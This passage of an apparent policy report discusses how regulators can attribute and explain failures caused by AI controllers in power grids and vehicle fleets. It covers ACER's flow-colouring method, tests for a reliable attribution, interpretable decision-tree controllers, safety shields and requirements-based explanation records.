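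- Power flow colouring starts by separating the power behind each zone's net exports or imports from the power behind its internal trade. It then calculates how each affects the lines.

ACER compared power flow colouring and full line decomposition on a case with a known answer. If every zone's exports and imports balance, no flow should be attributed to trade between zones. Power flow colouring always attributes none. Full line decomposition may attribute some, because it can pair a power plant near a border with consumers on the other side.

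This test shows which method fits the legal question, but it doesn't prove that power flow colouring finds the true origin of the electricity. ACER states that any division of the total flow is "a mathematical construct" whose design must follow its purpose, and it accepts that the rival method might be useful for tracing the source of the physical flow.

The dispute continued after a method was named. TenneT, which runs grids in the Netherlands and Germany, argued for full line decomposition, while operators from eight other countries supported power flow colouring. The French and German regulators voted against the draft in ACER's working group. In September 2024, the EU's General Court had already annulled an earlier ruling in favour of the same cost-sharing rules, partly because the ruling gave too few reasons for the choice of method.

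Companies and regulators in transport can learn from this even though their rules leave the method open. Whoever chooses a method should be able to justify it by the question it answers. For incident reports and inquiries, a rule that specifies the question and the baseline will probably last longer than one that names an algorithm. Costs that recur every month do need a named method, because the parties have to predict their bills and would otherwise each calculate their own.

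### Tests for a reliable attribution

A regulator should apply five tests before relying on an attribution to fine a company or change a rule. Trade secrets and divided ownership of data make each test harder to apply.

The analyst should state the event and the baseline before seeing the result, because A's share depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is what a fleet ordinarily draws, only the fleet's owner has the records, and the owner may call them commercially sensitive. A fixed allowance for each fleet avoids this problem because anyone can check it.

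**Agreement with a replay or simulation.** The replay should check the outcomes that went into the calculation, such as whether A and B together really draw 10 MW. An attribution of 4 MW to the price can easily be misread as meaning that A would have drawn 4 MW less at the ordinary price. It would have drawn 5 MW less, because near departures make no difference unless the price is low.

Cases with known answers, like ACER's balanced zones, are also useful for checking attributions. For learned controllers, Sarpong and Commey recommend scrambling the controller's parameters. If the attribution barely changes, it does not depend on what the controller learned.

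When controllers have different owners, there may be nobody who can replay them all. Each company could replay its own controller under an auditor's supervision and report only the resulting load in megawatts. That would be enough on the feeder, where the loads add up. If the controllers react to one another, the companies would have to exchange results after every simulated step, and each would learn more about its rivals.

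**Stability under small changes.** The analyst should repeat the calculation with changes that ought not to matter, such as a different random sample or meter readings at the limits of their accuracy. Suppose the feeder's meters could all be wrong by 10 per cent in the same direction. If an absent fleet is assumed to draw nothing, A's Shapley share of the overload is 2.17 MW on the recorded loads, but 2.92 MW if the true loads were 10 per cent higher and 1.42 MW if they were 10 per cent lower. A remains the largest contributor, so the ranking passes the test, but the size of A's bill fails because it could be wrong by about a third. A company can prevent this test by supplying hourly averages instead of raw readings.

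An outside party with no stake in an attribution result should be able to reproduce it. If two analyses differ, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output, use the same baseline, handle missing inputs the same way and have small enough sampling errors. Otherwise, the analyses may not really disagree.

Trade secrets often make it impossible to repeat an attribution analysis openly. A regulator's expert can work with sealed data, but then the other companies cannot check the result. This matters if they have to pay, because the General Court held that the reasons for a decision must allow those affected to understand its basis and defend their rights.

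One requirement is to disclose what the analysis leaves out. ACER does this for a gap in power flow colouring. The method requires data on which power plants are producing for export, but nobody has that data, so operators substitute an expected pattern. ACER accepts that a pattern designed for an exporting zone can distort the result when the zone is importing. A company can likewise describe the kind of data it withheld without revealing the data. But it cannot disclose gaps in records it has never seen, so someone with access to every owner's records has to compile the full list of gaps.

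### Replacing black boxes with readable controllers

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post hoc explanation altogether. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, but one that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may rely on different inputs from those the black box uses.

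Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must perform worse. In a project to predict grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results improved the predictions much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Rudin therefore considers a ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. Under that rule, according to the paper, deployers would probably rarely use black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

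Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. In 100 three-week test runs, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, compared with 37 for the network. Yet the tree chose the same action as the network in only 78.3 per cent of test states. It relied mainly on how the substations were connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded.

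The tree was therefore the better controller but a poor explanation of the network. An investigator who used it to explain the network's decisions would get the action wrong more than a fifth of the time, and would often cite the wrong data even when the action matched. The network was only partly trained, so a better-trained one might have beaten the tree. By contrast, the decision tree for the campus battery in Karlsruhe lost most of the profit.

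A policy must also be simple enough to follow in the time available. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that people must be able to read a policy and simulate it themselves. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree has 100 end points, and reaching one can take up to 18 questions. That is manageable for an investigator at a desk but too slow for an operator with ten seconds.

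Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise that leaves the learned controller unchanged and adds a "shield" that blocks actions that are too risky. A hierarchy of decision trees explains the shield, starting with whether the situation is safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. Operators can then see why the shield intervened, but not why the controller chose one permitted action over another. For approval, the reason for the intervention is often more important.

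Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for single controllers that use tabular data, such as those in many chargers and batteries. Regulators could reasonably adopt Rudin's milder proposal, which would require companies selling a black box to report how well interpretable models perform.

Replacing every neural network with a readable rule would make each agent easier to check, but analysts would still need to simulate what the agents do together. Fleet A's rule fits on one line, and the feeder still tripped. The rules that made data centres disconnect together and Waymo's cars wait at dark signals were simple too.

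### Relying on tests and outcomes

A regulator might also decide that explanations are unnecessary. The public cares whether cars hit people and whether the power stays on, and a regulator can measure both without knowing how the software works. Explanations may be wrong, or may persuade people to trust a bad system. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers* compares explanations to drugs, which companies must test on patients even when the biology is plausible. The same reasoning supports testing the vehicles and controllers themselves.

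This is right for stopping a dangerous service, as California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars shows. Explanations also need testing.

Outcome data are much weaker for rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet fails in fewer than one large power cut in a hundred, a regulator would need to see about 300 of them without a failure. No fleet is likely to experience that many. A simulation could supply them, but its designers would first have to understand what makes the fleet fail, including the queue for remote assistance.

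A model can also perform well for the wrong reasons. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a model can do well in tests and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Average results also hide problems within individual runs. In one of Dmitruka and Freivalds' test runs, the decision tree finished all three weeks but briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent above its limit.

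Scale is an added problem for fleets, since Waymo's confirmation checks had a good record until the San Francisco blackout. We also cannot determine from outcomes who should pay for a failure or which rule to change.

### Tracing behaviour back to requirements

A different criticism is that most explanations stop too early. Knowing that A charged because the price was low doesn't establish whether A was supposed to do that. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore connect each decision to the written requirement behind it. Their method works as follows:

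1. Developers and experts in the field write each requirement as a short scenario, such as "if a staff card is available and the goal is coffee, the kitchen is an option".
2. Whenever an agent makes a decision, it records the trigger, what it believed, the criteria it applied and the action it took. The record includes the requirement's identifier.
3. When a user asks why the agent did something, a program finds the record, looks up the requirement and checks whether the decision complied with it.
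4. The program gives the user the agent's beliefs together with the requirement.

A monitoring program also checks for violations while the agents are running. In a test on an agent that fetches coffee, the method detected a range of deliberately planted errors. This shows that the method can work on a small program, but the test doesn't show whether it would work on a fleet or a grid.

For accountability, this is the most promising of the three alternatives, because courts and regulators usually want to compare what happened with what should have happened. On the feeder, where no controller broke a rule, an investigator would see from the records that the fleets' combined load had no limit.

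The method works only if the recorded criteria are the ones the agent used. This is straightforward for explicit rules. A neural network has no such criteria to record, so developers would have to add them afterwards, which raises the faithfulness problems that Rudin describes.

Decisions that no single component made are also hard to trace. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff considers explaining individual components necessary but not sufficient. The paper proposes a separate recorder and explainer for each component, with one interface that passes a user's questions to the right explainer. It does not specify what the interface should do when an outcome arose from several agents interacting. "Why didn't you stop?" is harder to answer than "Why did you turn?" because the recorders may contain no data on options the system did not choose. Investigators also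 need to know that nobody has tampered with the recorders.

### One company or many owners

The best response to these objections depends on who owns the agents. A robotaxi company controls its cars' software, their requirements and the staffing of remote assistance. It can replace a controller across the fleet, trace decisions to requirements and replay an entire evening of fleet operations. The regulator mainly lacks access, so it needs powers to demand records, send in auditors and examine trade secrets under seal. The regulator can also act on outcomes alone, because one permit covers the fleet.

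On a grid, a power company can make its own plants explainable and still not know why a neighbour's plant disconnected. Somebody has to write the requirements for the whole group, such as the limit on a shared line, and somebody with authority has to enforce them. The owners also need to agree on clocks, data formats, baselines and cost-sharing rules before a failure, because afterwards each will know which choice favours it. A neutral body then has to combine their records.

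The boundary sometimes falls within transport or within energy, rather than between them. When cars from two robotaxi companies block each other at a junction, investigators face divided records, as they do on a grid. When one supplier schedules thousands of car chargers, a regulator can demand the same fleet-wide replay as from a robotaxi company, though it would still need the grid operator's data on the power line.
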